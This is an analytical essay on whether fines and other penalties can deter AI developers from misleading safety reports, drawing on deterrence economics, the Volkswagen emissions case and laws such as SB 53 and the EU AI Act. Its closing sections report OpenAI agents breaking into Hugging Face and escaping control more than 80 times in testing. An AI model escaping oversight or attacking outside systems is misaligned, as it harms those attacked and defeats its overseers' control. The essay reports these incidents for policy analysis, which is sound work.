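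Even an established regulator pursues only some of the cases open to it. From 2001 to 2014, the SEC issued an average of 54 accounting enforcement releases a year, while shareholders filed about 220 securities class actions a year, according to figures cited by Dyck and colleagues (2023). The ratio between these counts is not the chance of punishment, because they cover different cases and some of the lawsuits were probably weak. But Dyck and colleagues note that the SEC does not have the budget to pursue every fraud. An office that polices AI developers alongside many other industries would face the same constraint.

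### What the developer expects

The Andersen case shows that the chance of exposure a company expects can be far from the actual chance. For a client that had already falsified its accounts, the chance may have risen from about a third to nearly one after the Enron scandal. But nobody had foreseen the collapse, so the higher chance could not have deterred the frauds it exposed. Closer scrutiny will deter AI developers from misreporting only if they expect it before they publish.

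Experience is a poor guide to p when p is low. If each misleading report carries an independent 2% chance of punishment, there is an 82% chance that ten reports will all go unpunished. Even after 34 reports, the chance that any has been punished is only about 50%. The few frontier developers could therefore go years without seeing a case and conclude that the risk is close to zero.

One well-publicised penalty might lead developers to overestimate p, the probability of being caught and punished. Publicity is inexpensive, so a regulator can sometimes increase deterrence by announcing what it already does. If an attorney general opens a confidential investigation, the actual chance of punishment rises, but other developers have no reason to change their behaviour until the case becomes public.

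A developer may also be able to judge better than the regulator how likely a particular misleading claim is to be caught. Its managers know whether the test logs contradict the published account and how many employees have seen them. If the logs are ambiguous and few people have seen them, the managers can reasonably expect the claim to go undetected unless one of those people talks.

Delay weakens the penalty further, as Bentham recognised. If the developer can earn 10% a year on its money, a three-year wait cuts the present value of the expected penalty from $200 million to $150 million, which is less than the gain. A company desperate for cash might discount the future at 30% a year, which would cut it to $91 million.

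Evidence can also disappear in the meantime, since the company may retire the model or delete the logs, and the testers may move to other jobs. If this cuts the chance of proving fault from 40% to 20%, p falls to 1%, and the expected penalty, discounted at 10% a year, is $75 million. Time can also help the regulator, since former employees may become more willing to talk and lawsuits may reveal documents. The regulator should therefore keep the power to punish old misleading reports, even though a late penalty deters less than a prompt one.

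The delay depends largely on the kind of claim. Outsiders can contradict a statement about a released model within weeks, too soon for discounting to matter much. Problems inside a company can take much longer to surface, even when the company isn't trying to hide them. For example, Anthropic disclosed its missing filters more than a year after the gap opened. Outsiders would probably need longer to find a test result that a company had deliberately shaded. By then, the developer might have replaced the model, and a correction would come too late to affect the decision to release it.

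## Whether severe penalties can make up for rare detection

If outsiders catch few misleading reports, a legislature can still try to deter developers by raising the penalty. In the running example that means $10 billion, or $100 billion for a claim about internal testing. This works only if the developer can pay, a court or regulator would impose the penalty, the developer fears it as much as the arithmetic implies, and it doesn't provoke behaviour that cancels the benefit. Economists and lawyers have attacked all of these assumptions, though some of their objections have good replies.

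### Whether the developer can pay

The largest fine a state can collect may be less than the company's valuation. Much of a young developer's value lies in profits that investors expect later and in staff who can resign. A fine large enough to threaten the company would reduce those expected profits and drive away some of the staff, so a state that fined a $20 billion company half its value might not be able to collect the $10 billion.

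Differences in size cause a further problem. If the developer in the example were worth only $5 billion, deterring it would take a p of at least 4%. A $5 billion fine would then also deter a developer worth $500 billion with the same gain, though the fine is only 1% of that developer's value. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) shows more generally that the best fine is usually below the wealth of the richest offenders, and may be below the wealth of most of them. If a government instead relied on enormous fines and few inspectors, it would deter only the richest companies.

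The state could make every developer deposit the money before releasing a model. If a $10 billion deposit earned five percentage points less than the developer could make by investing the money elsewhere, it would cost the developer $500 million a year, more than the gain from misreporting. Honest developers would bear this cost too.

Punishing the people who make the decision is a more promising way round the ceiling. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its accounts. An executive who knowingly certifies false accounts risks up to 10 years in prison, and one who does so wilfully risks up to 20. A similar law could require a developer's chief executive to sign its system cards.

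Personal punishment can work where a fine on the company cannot, because an executive receives only a small part of the gain. Suppose the chief executive expects a $5 million bonus from the earlier release. With p at 2%, the punishment must be as bad for them as losing $250 million. If they dread a year in prison as much as losing $25 million, that means a ten-year sentence. The punishment is still fifty times the gain, but a court can impose it. The company could raise the bonus, or reimburse the executive's fines where the law allows it, but it cannot serve the prison sentence on the executive's behalf.

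A signature may also make fault easier to prove, since an executive who has certified the results cannot easily plead ignorance of the test logs. If it raised the chance of proof from 40% to 60%, p would rise from 2% to 3%. But a signature does not guarantee a conviction. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the health-care company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

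Polinsky and Shavell advise governments to use the largest possible fines before adding prison, which costs more. This advice suits a developer with large assets. If a developer could not pay a fine of G ÷ p, the threat of prison is worth adding, and it costs little if it deters everyone, because nobody goes to prison.

### Whether anyone would impose it

Andreoni's *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991) builds a theory on Becker's suspicion that courts may be reluctant to impose very severe punishments. If courts convict only when they have no reasonable doubt, they will want to be surer of guilt when a wrongful conviction would do more harm. The chance of conviction therefore falls as the penalty rises, and imposing the maximum penalty for every offence may encourage crime. Andreoni concluded that fines should rise with the seriousness of the offence.

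In the running example, doubling the penalty from $10 billion to $20 billion doubles the expected penalty to $400 million if the chance of conviction stays the same. If judges respond by demanding stronger evidence, and the chance of proving fault drops from 40% to 20%, p falls to 1% and the expected penalty stays at $200 million. If the chance of proof drops to 15%, the expected penalty is only $150 million, and the harsher law deters less than the milder one. Raising the penalty increases deterrence only if the penalty rises by a larger factor than the chance of conviction falls.

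The objection is weaker outside criminal trials. A civil court or a regulator usually has to decide only whether misconduct is more likely than not, and a law can have one body decide fault and another set the penalty. But the people deciding fault will still know roughly how large the penalty would be, and a company with $20 billion at stake will spend more on lawyers and appeals than one with $20 million. Economists have also warned, as Dhami and al-Nowaihi note, that high fines may tempt enforcers to collude with offenders.

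A government may also hesitate to ruin a company that others depend on. In 2002 US prosecutors won a conviction against Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, for obstructing justice. The firm, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, collapsed, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Prosecutors came to rely more on agreements that suspend a case if the company pays and reforms. In 2013 the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges could hurt the economy. A government that uses a developer's models in its own offices and armed forces could face the same difficulty, and the threat of a severe penalty will not deter a developer that expects the government to back down.

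In 1981, the law professor John Coffee proposed a way to punish a company without wrecking it. The company would issue new shares to the state instead of paying cash. If a developer worth $100 billion had to give the state a tenth of its shares, its owners would lose $10 billion, but the company would keep its cash, staff and customers. This removes much of the reason for leniency and lets the state reach wealth that the company does not hold in cash. The penalty still cannot exceed the company's value.

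### Whether the developer fears it in proportion

If developers are risk averse, the best fine may be below the maximum. In one of Kaplow's examples, the highest possible fine is about 11.9 units of wealth but the best fine is 9.84, because a smaller fine imposed a little more often exposes undeterred offenders to less risk. The difference is modest, and Kaplow doubted that risk aversion could explain why so many real fines are tiny compared with offenders' wealth.

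Impatience is a bigger problem for the theory. A developer may believe that a race between AI companies will soon be decided, and that a penalty three years from now will reach it only if it is neither bankrupt nor too important to punish. Suppose it sees a 20% chance of still being punishable then and could earn 10% a year on its money. The expected penalty falls from $200 million to about $30 million, and the nominal penalty needed to deter this developer rises to about $67 billion. The penalty needed therefore depends on the developer's forecast, and a developer that expects the race to end within a year could discount any later fine almost to nothing.

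A penalty that takes effect immediately meets this objection better than a larger fine. A regulator could order the developer to withdraw the model or postpone its next release as soon as it proves that a report was misleading. A company that thinks a few months will decide the race has more to fear from a three-month delay than from a fine in 2030. A company that believes it is about to win also has the most to lose, so it may be unusually cautious about anything that could disqualify it.

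### What else a very large penalty changes

If every offence carries the same severe penalty, the penalty gives offenders no reason to choose a lesser offence over a greater one. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (first published in 1970), wrote that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Economists call the incentive to stop at the lesser offence marginal deterrence. The philosophers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham had made the same point in the eighteenth century.

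Suppose that the developer could gain $200 million by omitting an embarrassing test result, or $350 million by inventing a whole set of results. If each offence carries a 2% chance of a $10 billion penalty, the expected penalty is $200 million. Omission then brings no net gain on average, while invention brings $150 million, so the developer would choose invention. If $10 billion is the most the company can pay, the legislature can make omission the better choice only by cutting its penalty. At $2 billion, the expected penalty for omission falls to $40 million and the net gain rises to $160 million, slightly more than for invention. But a developer that could gain $100 million by an omission, and would have been honest under the harsher rule, will now misreport.

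Regulators may do better to look harder for the more serious offence. Stigler expected the state to pursue larger crimes more tenaciously and punish them more severely. If investigators could double the chance of punishing an invented result to 4%, the expected penalty would be $400 million, and the developer would not invent results even with the penalty at its maximum. Regulators can do this only where they can direct their effort at a particular offence. An examiner reading a system card may come across either offence and cannot know beforehand which to look for.

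The same reasoning applies after the first offence. A company that expects a single exposure to destroy it has nothing more to lose by deleting the logs, lying to investigators or misleading the public about its next model. A legislature can restore the incentive to stop by punishing the cover-up separately and by reducing the penalty for a company that corrects its own report. Both remedies work only if the ordinary penalty for misreporting would not already destroy the company.

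A large penalty also makes concealment more worthwhile. A developer can keep doubts out of written messages, restrict who sees the logs, or pass sensitive test results through its lawyers. If these steps halve the chance of punishment from 2% to 1%, they are worth up to $100 million to a developer facing a $10 billion penalty, but only $10 million if the penalty is $1 billion. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one, because offenders spend resources on avoiding punishment. This spending produces nothing useful and makes offences harder to detect.

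The strength of this objection depends on how concealment works. Suppose the government follows Becker and moves from a $10 billion fine with a 2% chance of punishment to a $20 billion fine with a 1% chance. If concealment halves the chance of punishment, it is worth $100 million under either policy, so the developer has no new reason to hide. If concealment instead lowers the chance by one percentage point whatever the starting chance, its value rises from $100 million to $200 million, and under the higher fine it eliminates the risk. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* describes a reply to Malik based on this difference. Fewer inspections can make hiding less effective, and if that effect is large enough, the highest fine may again be best.

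Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, found that the highest fine is efficient when offenders' efforts to hide respond more to the frequency of punishment than to its severity, but that harsher policies could still lead to fewer arrests and more crime. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) applied similar reasoning to cartels, companies that secretly agree on prices. In their model, a higher fine can lead cartels to hide better and overcharge customers more instead of deterring them, but only where the authorities run a leniency programme, which lets a cartel member escape punishment by confessing. Nobody has measured how much AI developers would spend on hiding misreporting.

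A harsher penalty can even make the people who enforce it less diligent. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014) studies inspectors whose superiors know how many offenders are caught, but not how hard the inspectors look or how many offenders there are. Few cases may mean that thorough inspectors deterred nearly everyone or that lazy ones missed nearly all the offenders. Because superiors can't tell which happened, an inspector rewarded only for cases will choose not to look hard.

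In one example, an office polices 800 reports, and the gains from misreporting are spread evenly between zero and $400 million. Companies misreport if their expected gain exceeds the expected penalty.

| Fine | Chance of punishment | Misleading reports | Reports punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 5% | 600 | 30 |
| $2 billion | 10% | 400 | 40 |
| $2 billion | 15% | 200 | 30 |
| $4 billion | 2.5% | 600 | 15 |
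| $4 billion | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| $4 billion | 7.5% | 200 | 15 |

With a $2 billion fine, the government would like a 15% chance of punishment. But an inspector can produce the same 30 cases with much less effort at a 5% chance, because more companies misreport. No reward based on cases will therefore get the inspector to raise the chance above 10%. Doubling the fine halves that limit to 5%. Half the companies misreport at either limit, so the government gains only lower inspection costs. Buechel and Muehlheusser show that with other distributions of companies' gains from misreporting, the higher fine can weaken deterrence.

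The result depends on inspectors who don't care how much misconduct there is. If an inspector cares enough to look harder than the reward alone would justify, the paradox reverses, and a bigger reward for each case makes the inspector look less hard, because more offenders mean more cases. The problem also assumes that the government sees only the number of cases. Because there are few frontier developers, a legislature could pay an office for thorough examinations, whether or not they end in a penalty, and have someone else repeat a sample of them.

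Finally, a developer may avoid a regime with very large penalties. A voluntary scheme that offers members prestige or market access must first attract them. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, an unsigned draft posted to the forum LessWrong in 2026, presents a simple model of this problem. The forum's automated filter rejected it under a rule against text written with language models, so the draft carries no authority, but its algebra is correct and easy to check.

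In the model, a developer can join and follow the rules, join and secretly break them, or stay out and earn nothing from the scheme. The inputs are invented. Membership is worth 0.48 and compliance costs 0.20. Breaking the rules gains a developer another 0.35, but hiding it costs 0.10. A cheat has a 50% chance of being fined, and an honest member has a 6% chance of being fined by mistake. Since a cheat also saves the cost of compliance, its advantage before fines is 0.35 + 0.20 − 0.10, or 0.45. It is 44 percentage points more likely to be fined than an honest member, so the fine must exceed 0.45 ÷ 0.44, about 1.02, to deter cheating. An honest member gains 0.48 − 0.20, or 0.28, before fines. This must cover its expected fine, so the fine must be below 0.28 ÷ 0.06, about 4.67. Any fine between these limits gives developers reason to join and comply.

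When detection is rare, there may be no fine that both deters cheating and attracts members. If a cheat is sanctioned 2% of the time and an honest member 1% of the time, the fine has to be above 45 to deter cheating and below 28 to attract members. If honest members are sanctioned only 0.2% of the time, a fine between 25 and 140 can do both. With these inputs, such a fine exists only if an honest member's risk of sanction is less than about 38% of a cheat's, however small both risks are.

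A compulsory law is harder to avoid than a voluntary scheme, because a developer that stays out of a country loses its customers there. Companies still weigh whether to take part. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, citing legal uncertainty, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, some small and foreign companies left American stock markets, although economists disagree about how many left because of it. A large country can therefore set higher penalties than a voluntary scheme can, provided that most developers need its market.

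### The evidence on certainty and severity

If companies considered only the expected penalty, doubling the chance of punishment would deter exactly as much as doubling the penalty. Most studies of ordinary crime have found that the two do not deter equally. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a research review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concluded that the chance of being caught deters far more than the severity of the sentence, and that lengthening already long sentences deters little. Nagin added that the evidence on the chance of being caught is almost entirely about arrest, with much less on the chance of conviction after arrest. For AI developers, this supports spending on examining reports and noticing problems, but it is unclear how much deterrence better proof of fault would add.

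The economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary reached a similar view in *Criminal Deterrence* (2017). They found that crime responds to the number of police and to job prospects, and found weaker evidence that it responds to harsher sentences. In a separate study of 242 American cities between 1960 and 2010, they estimated that 10% more police reduces violent crime by about 3.4% and property crime by about 1.7%. Some of that effect may come from police keeping offenders off the streets rather than from fear of arrest.

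McCrary and David Lee tested severity in Florida, where offenders face much harsher punishment from the day they turn 18. If severity deterred strongly, offending should drop sharply on that birthday, but it fell by only about 2%. A study by Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova (2009) found a larger effect. In 2006 Italy released thousands of prisoners early, on condition that anyone who committed another serious offence within five years would serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. Prisoners who had committed similar crimes therefore faced different extra sentences, depending only on when they had entered prison. Each additional month of expected sentence reduced reoffending by about 1.3%.

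The two results may be compatible. The Italian prisoners had each learned how long their extra sentence would be, and many were old enough to plan ahead. The Florida offenders were teenagers who may not have known or cared what would change on their birthday. A developer's managers and lawyers are more like the Italian prisoners, so the weak effects among young offenders probably understate how strongly a company would respond to a clear threat.

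There is less evidence on companies. Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues combined 80 estimates from 58 studies in *What Works?* (2016), a systematic review of corporate crime deterrence. They compared new laws, punitive sanctions, regulators' other actions and combinations of these. The combinations had a significant deterrent effect, but there was no strong evidence that punishment alone did. The studies covered many kinds of offence and differed in quality, and few companies have ever faced a $10 billion fine, so we can't tell from the review how well one would work.

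In field studies, the chance and severity of punishment often change together. Earnhart and Friesen (2012), in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, point out that separating their effects also requires knowing what people and companies believe about enforcement. In laboratory experiments, researchers avoid this problem by telling participants the odds of punishment. Friesen (2012), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, varied the two separately in an experiment with students at the University of Queensland. Raising the penalty deterred them more than an equivalent increase in the chance of punishment did, the opposite of what most studies of crime find.

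In one experiment, participants took a five-minute quiz and reported their own scores, while the researchers varied the chance of a check and the punishment for lying. More checks brought reported scores closer to those of a group whose scores were always checked, though not steadily. When the chance of a check was 1%, a harsher punishment made no apparent difference, even when participants could lose their own money. Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021) describe the results of such experiments as mixed.

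Friesen's result is what one would expect from risk-averse people who know the exact odds and pay at once. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to guess the odds, and punishment comes late. Mungan (2017), in *The certainty versus the severity of punishment, repeat offenders, and stigmatization*, offers another way to reconcile the findings: being caught damages an offender's reputation and may bring harsher treatment next time. A higher chance of being caught raises these expected losses as well as the expected fine, whereas a bigger fine raises only the expected fine. Buechel and Muehlheusser suggest that inspectors' behaviour may also explain why studies struggle to confirm Becker's theory.

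The quiz is the closest laboratory match to a developer that believes detection is very unlikely, and harsher penalties had no effect in it. But the sums were small, and the participants had no lawyers to work out their expected losses. Together, the studies provide no evidence that a penalty fifty times larger reliably makes up for a chance of punishment fifty times lower. A severe penalty may still add a good deal of deterrence once the chance of punishment is high enough for managers to take seriously.

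### Volkswagen

Volkswagen paid one of the largest bills any company has paid for misleading a regulator. From 2008 it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected an official emissions test. The software reduced the controls on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide. Its test measurements were accurate but did not describe ordinary use, and the same is true when an AI developer makes only a weak effort to elicit its model's capabilities in the test that counts.

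The official tests missed the deception for years. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hoped to show that American diesel cars were cleaner than European ones, and paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three of them on the road. The study cost less than $100,000. The two Volkswagens greatly exceeded the limit, and the BMW generally met it. The researchers published their findings in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars, but California's regulator tested them again and they still failed. In September 2015, with regulators refusing to approve its next models, the company admitted the deception.

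By 2020 the scandal had cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, compensation, buybacks and legal expenses. The company pleaded guilty in the United States, and a court there sent two employees to prison, one of them for seven years. In 2025 a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers.

Suppose the software saved Volkswagen $300 a car (an invented figure), or $3.3 billion in total. If managers had foreseen a loss of about $35 billion, a 10% chance of punishment would have been enough to deter a company that considered only average gains and losses. They had little reason to foresee it. In 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines had paid about $83 million in civil penalties for similar devices in 1.3 million engines, roughly $64 each. When shareholders later sued Volkswagen for concealing the risk, it argued that the largest fine of this kind before its own, $100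 million in 2014, had come to no more than $91 a car. A company that expected a fine of $91 a car and saved $300 would have cheated even if it were certain to be caught.

The law already allowed penalties far larger than those companies had actually paid. The US Clean Air Act set a maximum of $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars first identified. Volkswagen's claim about what it had expected deserves some suspicion because the company was defending itself, but the earlier settlements are on record, and managers could plan around those much lower figures.

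Volkswagen's punishment showed other manufacturers that penalties could be much higher, but it didn't stop all of them. According to US prosecutors, the Japanese truck maker Hino submitted false engine data from 2010 until 2019, four years after the scandal broke. In 2023 the engine maker Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion, the largest civil penalty under the Clean Air Act, over devices in pickup trucks that included models from 2016 to 2019. Cummins denied acting in bad faith. Companies that considered such devices and decided against them leave no court records, so these cases can't show how many Volkswagen's losses deterred.

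## What the law can impose on AI developers for a misleading report

Volkswagen's maximum fine was billions of dollars because the Clean Air Act capped the fine for each car, and the company had sold hundreds of thousands of them. Legislators have mostly capped fines on AI developers for each violation, and a misleading system card may count as a single violation. How much a developer can lose therefore depends on how courts count violations and whether older laws against deception also apply.

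### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in effect since the start of 2026, forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A developer could therefore break this rule by understating a model's bioweapons score, but probably not by inflating its coding score.

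California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty for large developers of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk either, but the section sets no penalty for them if they do.

In the running example, the developer gains $200 million by misreporting. If California fined the developer $1 million, the developer would still keep $199 million, so the fine could not deter it even if punishment were certain. With a 2% chance of punishment, the expected penalty is $20,000.

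An earlier version of the bill had a $10 million cap, which legislators cut to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns. The cut made no difference to the developer in the example, since even $10 million is only a twentieth of its gain. At a 2% chance of punishment, a $10 million penalty deters only offences that gain up to $200,000, so the cut matters only for offences that earn very little.

SB 53 exempts a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer whose manager had told testers to stop improving their prompts could not claim good faith. A developer that sincerely believed in counting only one attempt per task could claim good faith, but it would also have to defend that choice as reasonable. An honest but careless developer might fail the reasonableness test, so the ban on misleading statements extends beyond knowing or reckless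 deception.

In practice, developers may find it easy to claim reasonableness. The committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. They must explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risk, and large developers must publish summaries of their assessments and results. A missing score is therefore not a violation in itself, and the attorney general would have to show that its absence made the summary misleading.

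SB 53 also did not cover the best-known incident of its first year, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A developer must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury or amounts to a catastrophe, and the attack injured nobody. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this omission a mistake, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

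### New York, Congress and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar design. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The version the legislature passed in 2025 allowed $10 million and $30 million, so New York cut its caps by 90%, the same proportion as California.

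The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would define violations differently. It would forbid a developer to knowingly make an inaccurate statement, or convey a false impression, in the report it publishes with each new model. The phrase "false impression" would make omissions easier to punish than they are in California. But because the ban covers only what a developer does "knowingly," it would not apply to one that merely suspected its score was too low and published it without checking. The ban would also apply only to that report, not to blog posts or the confidential summaries of risk from internal use that large developers would send to the government. Those summaries would still carry some legal risk, because lying to a federal agency is already a crime.

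The bill's maximum is also $1 million per violation, but each day that a violation continues would count separately. If a misleading report stayed online for a year, the penalty could reach $365 million, and after three years about $1.1 billion. But the bill does not define when a misleading statement stops being a violation, so a court might instead decide that the violation happened only on the day of publication and cap the penalty at $1 million.

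Daily counting would make the penalty grow with delay, as Bentham advised. It would also give a developer a reason to correct its own report, since that would stop the count. The penalty would still be small for a company with a 2% chance of punishment, because daily fines would take more than 27 years to reach $10 billion.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model, which a developer racing its rivals might fear more than a fine. But the Secretary could do so only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and a misleading report alone would not be enough.

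The European Union's AI Act has the highest cap on fines of any law written for AI developers. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since August 2026 and can use it only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

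The article mentions "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" only in replies to the Commission's formal requests for information, and a system card on a company's website is not such a reply. The Commission could still fine a developer for breaking the Act's other rules, which require providers of the riskiest models to test them and document the results. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice have also promised to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models. A developer that published a misleading system card would probably have to make this report misleading too, or submit one that contradicted the card.

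The EU cap of 3% is based on a company's turnover in the previous financial year, so it lags well behind this year's gains when a company is growing as fast as OpenAI. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue for 2025 at just over $20 billion. On that figure the cap is about $600 million, which would deter a developer with $200 million to gain only if p were at least 33%. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, a projection from recent sales, was near $70 billion. OpenAI has not confirmed the figure. If the cap were 3% of that amount, it would be $2.1 billion, and p would have to be at least 9.5%.

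The Commission may also fine a company much less than the maximum. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers with their Facebook profiles. The Commission found that automatic matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million, when the maximum was 1% of turnover for each of two infringements, or roughly €500 million in total. Facebook said that its errors were not intentional, and the merger's approval stood.

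That case resembles an AI developer's misleading report more closely than most, because Facebook understated what its technology could do. The Commission learned the truth from a change Facebook made to its product. The fine was a little over a fifth of the maximum. A fifth of $2.1 billion is $420 million, which would deter a $200 million gain only if p were at least about 48%.

### Older laws against deception

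California's Unfair Competition Law predates AI models and forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. The state has to prove only that a company's statements were likely to deceive the public, not that the company knew they were false. This makes proving fault, one of the four steps behind p, easier, but it also exposes developers to liability for honest errors.

The maximum is only $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants, charging $1,250 for each misleading communication, such as a brochure. An appeal court reduced the total to $302 million, or about 240,000 violations. At the full $2,500 each, the same number of violations would cost about $600 million, far more than SB 53 allows for one misleading system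 card.

Reaching $10 billion would take four million violations. Few customers read system cards, so even a developer with millions of Californian customers might not come close. The state would do better to rely on statements that many people saw, such as a safety claim on a product page. Judges also have to consider the seriousness of the misconduct and the company's assets, and the constitution forbids excessive fines.

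Securities law covers what a company tells its investors, and it matters more once a developer sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed an amended registration statement for such a sale on 10 November 2026, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. US law prohibits a company from making materially misleading statements in connection with the sale of its shares, and most courts treat recklessness as sufficient fault. If the registration statement itself contains a misstatement, investors who lose money can usually recover from the company without proving that it meant to mislead them.

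The Securities and Exchange Commission can seek a penalty of about $1.2 million per violation, or the company's gain from the violation if that is larger, and can also make the company give up its profits. A developer that gained $200 million would then lose about $400 million. The loss is twice the gain, however large, so it deters only if p is at least 50%.

Lawsuits by investors can cost more. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion loses 2% of its value when the truth comes out, and investors who bought a fifth of its shares at the inflated price sue. Their loss is $2 billion, and the prospect of paying that much would deter the developer if p is at least 10%. But such cases usually settle for a small fraction of the estimated loss. The loss also depends on what investors care about. If the share price doesn't fall when they learn that a model was better at designing pathogens than its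 developer had admitted, they have lost nothing and have no claim, however dangerous the model is.

### What the maximum penalties could deter

The table applies each cap to the developer that stands to gain $200 million. It assumes that the authority imposes the largest penalty available.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Smallest p that deters a $200 million gain | Largest gain deterred if p is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
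| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | None, even if punishment is certain | $20,000 |
| RAISE Act, a repeat violation | $3 million | None, even if punishment is certain | $60,000 |
| FRONTIER Act bill, one violation lasting a year | $365 million | 55% | $7.3 million |
| Unfair Competition Law, 240,000 violations | $600 million | 33% | $12 million |
| EU AI Act, 3% of $20 billion | $600 million | 33% | $12 million |
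| EU AI Act, 3% of $70 billion | $2.1 billion | 9.5% | $42 million |

Penalties from different authorities can add up, and once one authority has proved that a report was misleading, the others have much less to investigate. A developer with $70 billion in turnover that faced the EU's maximum and $600 million in California would lose $2.7 billion, enough to deter misreporting that gains it $200 million if p is at least 7.4%. For claims that outsiders can test on a released model, p might be about 8%, so the combined maximum could be barely enough. For claims about internal testing, p might be 0.2%, and the expected penalty would be $5.4 million.

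These estimates assume maximum fines, which authorities seldom impose, and a turnover that only the largest developers have. A developer with $1 billion in turnover faces a maximum EU fine of $30 million. If it could gain $200 million from a misleading report, the Unfair Competition Law would be the only law in the table to deter it. The FRONTIER Act, if passed, would also deter it, but only if the report stayed online for most of a year and punishment were close to certain.

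### Enforcement so far

In September 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had earlier challenged OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three more times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the dispute concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk and assigning a tier from one to three for each: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

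OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework. It called that framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements. According to the Midas Project, the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. No court has ruled on the allegation.

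The accusation is that OpenAI failed to follow a framework, so nobody has to prove that it meant to mislead anyone. Anyone can see from the system cards that the tiers are missing. If the Midas Project is right, the case would be among the easiest to prove, but the penalty would still be small. Three releases at $1 million each come to $3 million, and counting each missing tier separately would bring the total to $12 million. At a revenue of $70 billion a year, OpenAI would take in $12 million in an hour and a half.

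California's first large case against OpenAI relies on the older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's law on public nuisances (conduct that harms a whole community), but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because a business practice that breaks another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

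The case is partly about misleading safety statements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were self-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

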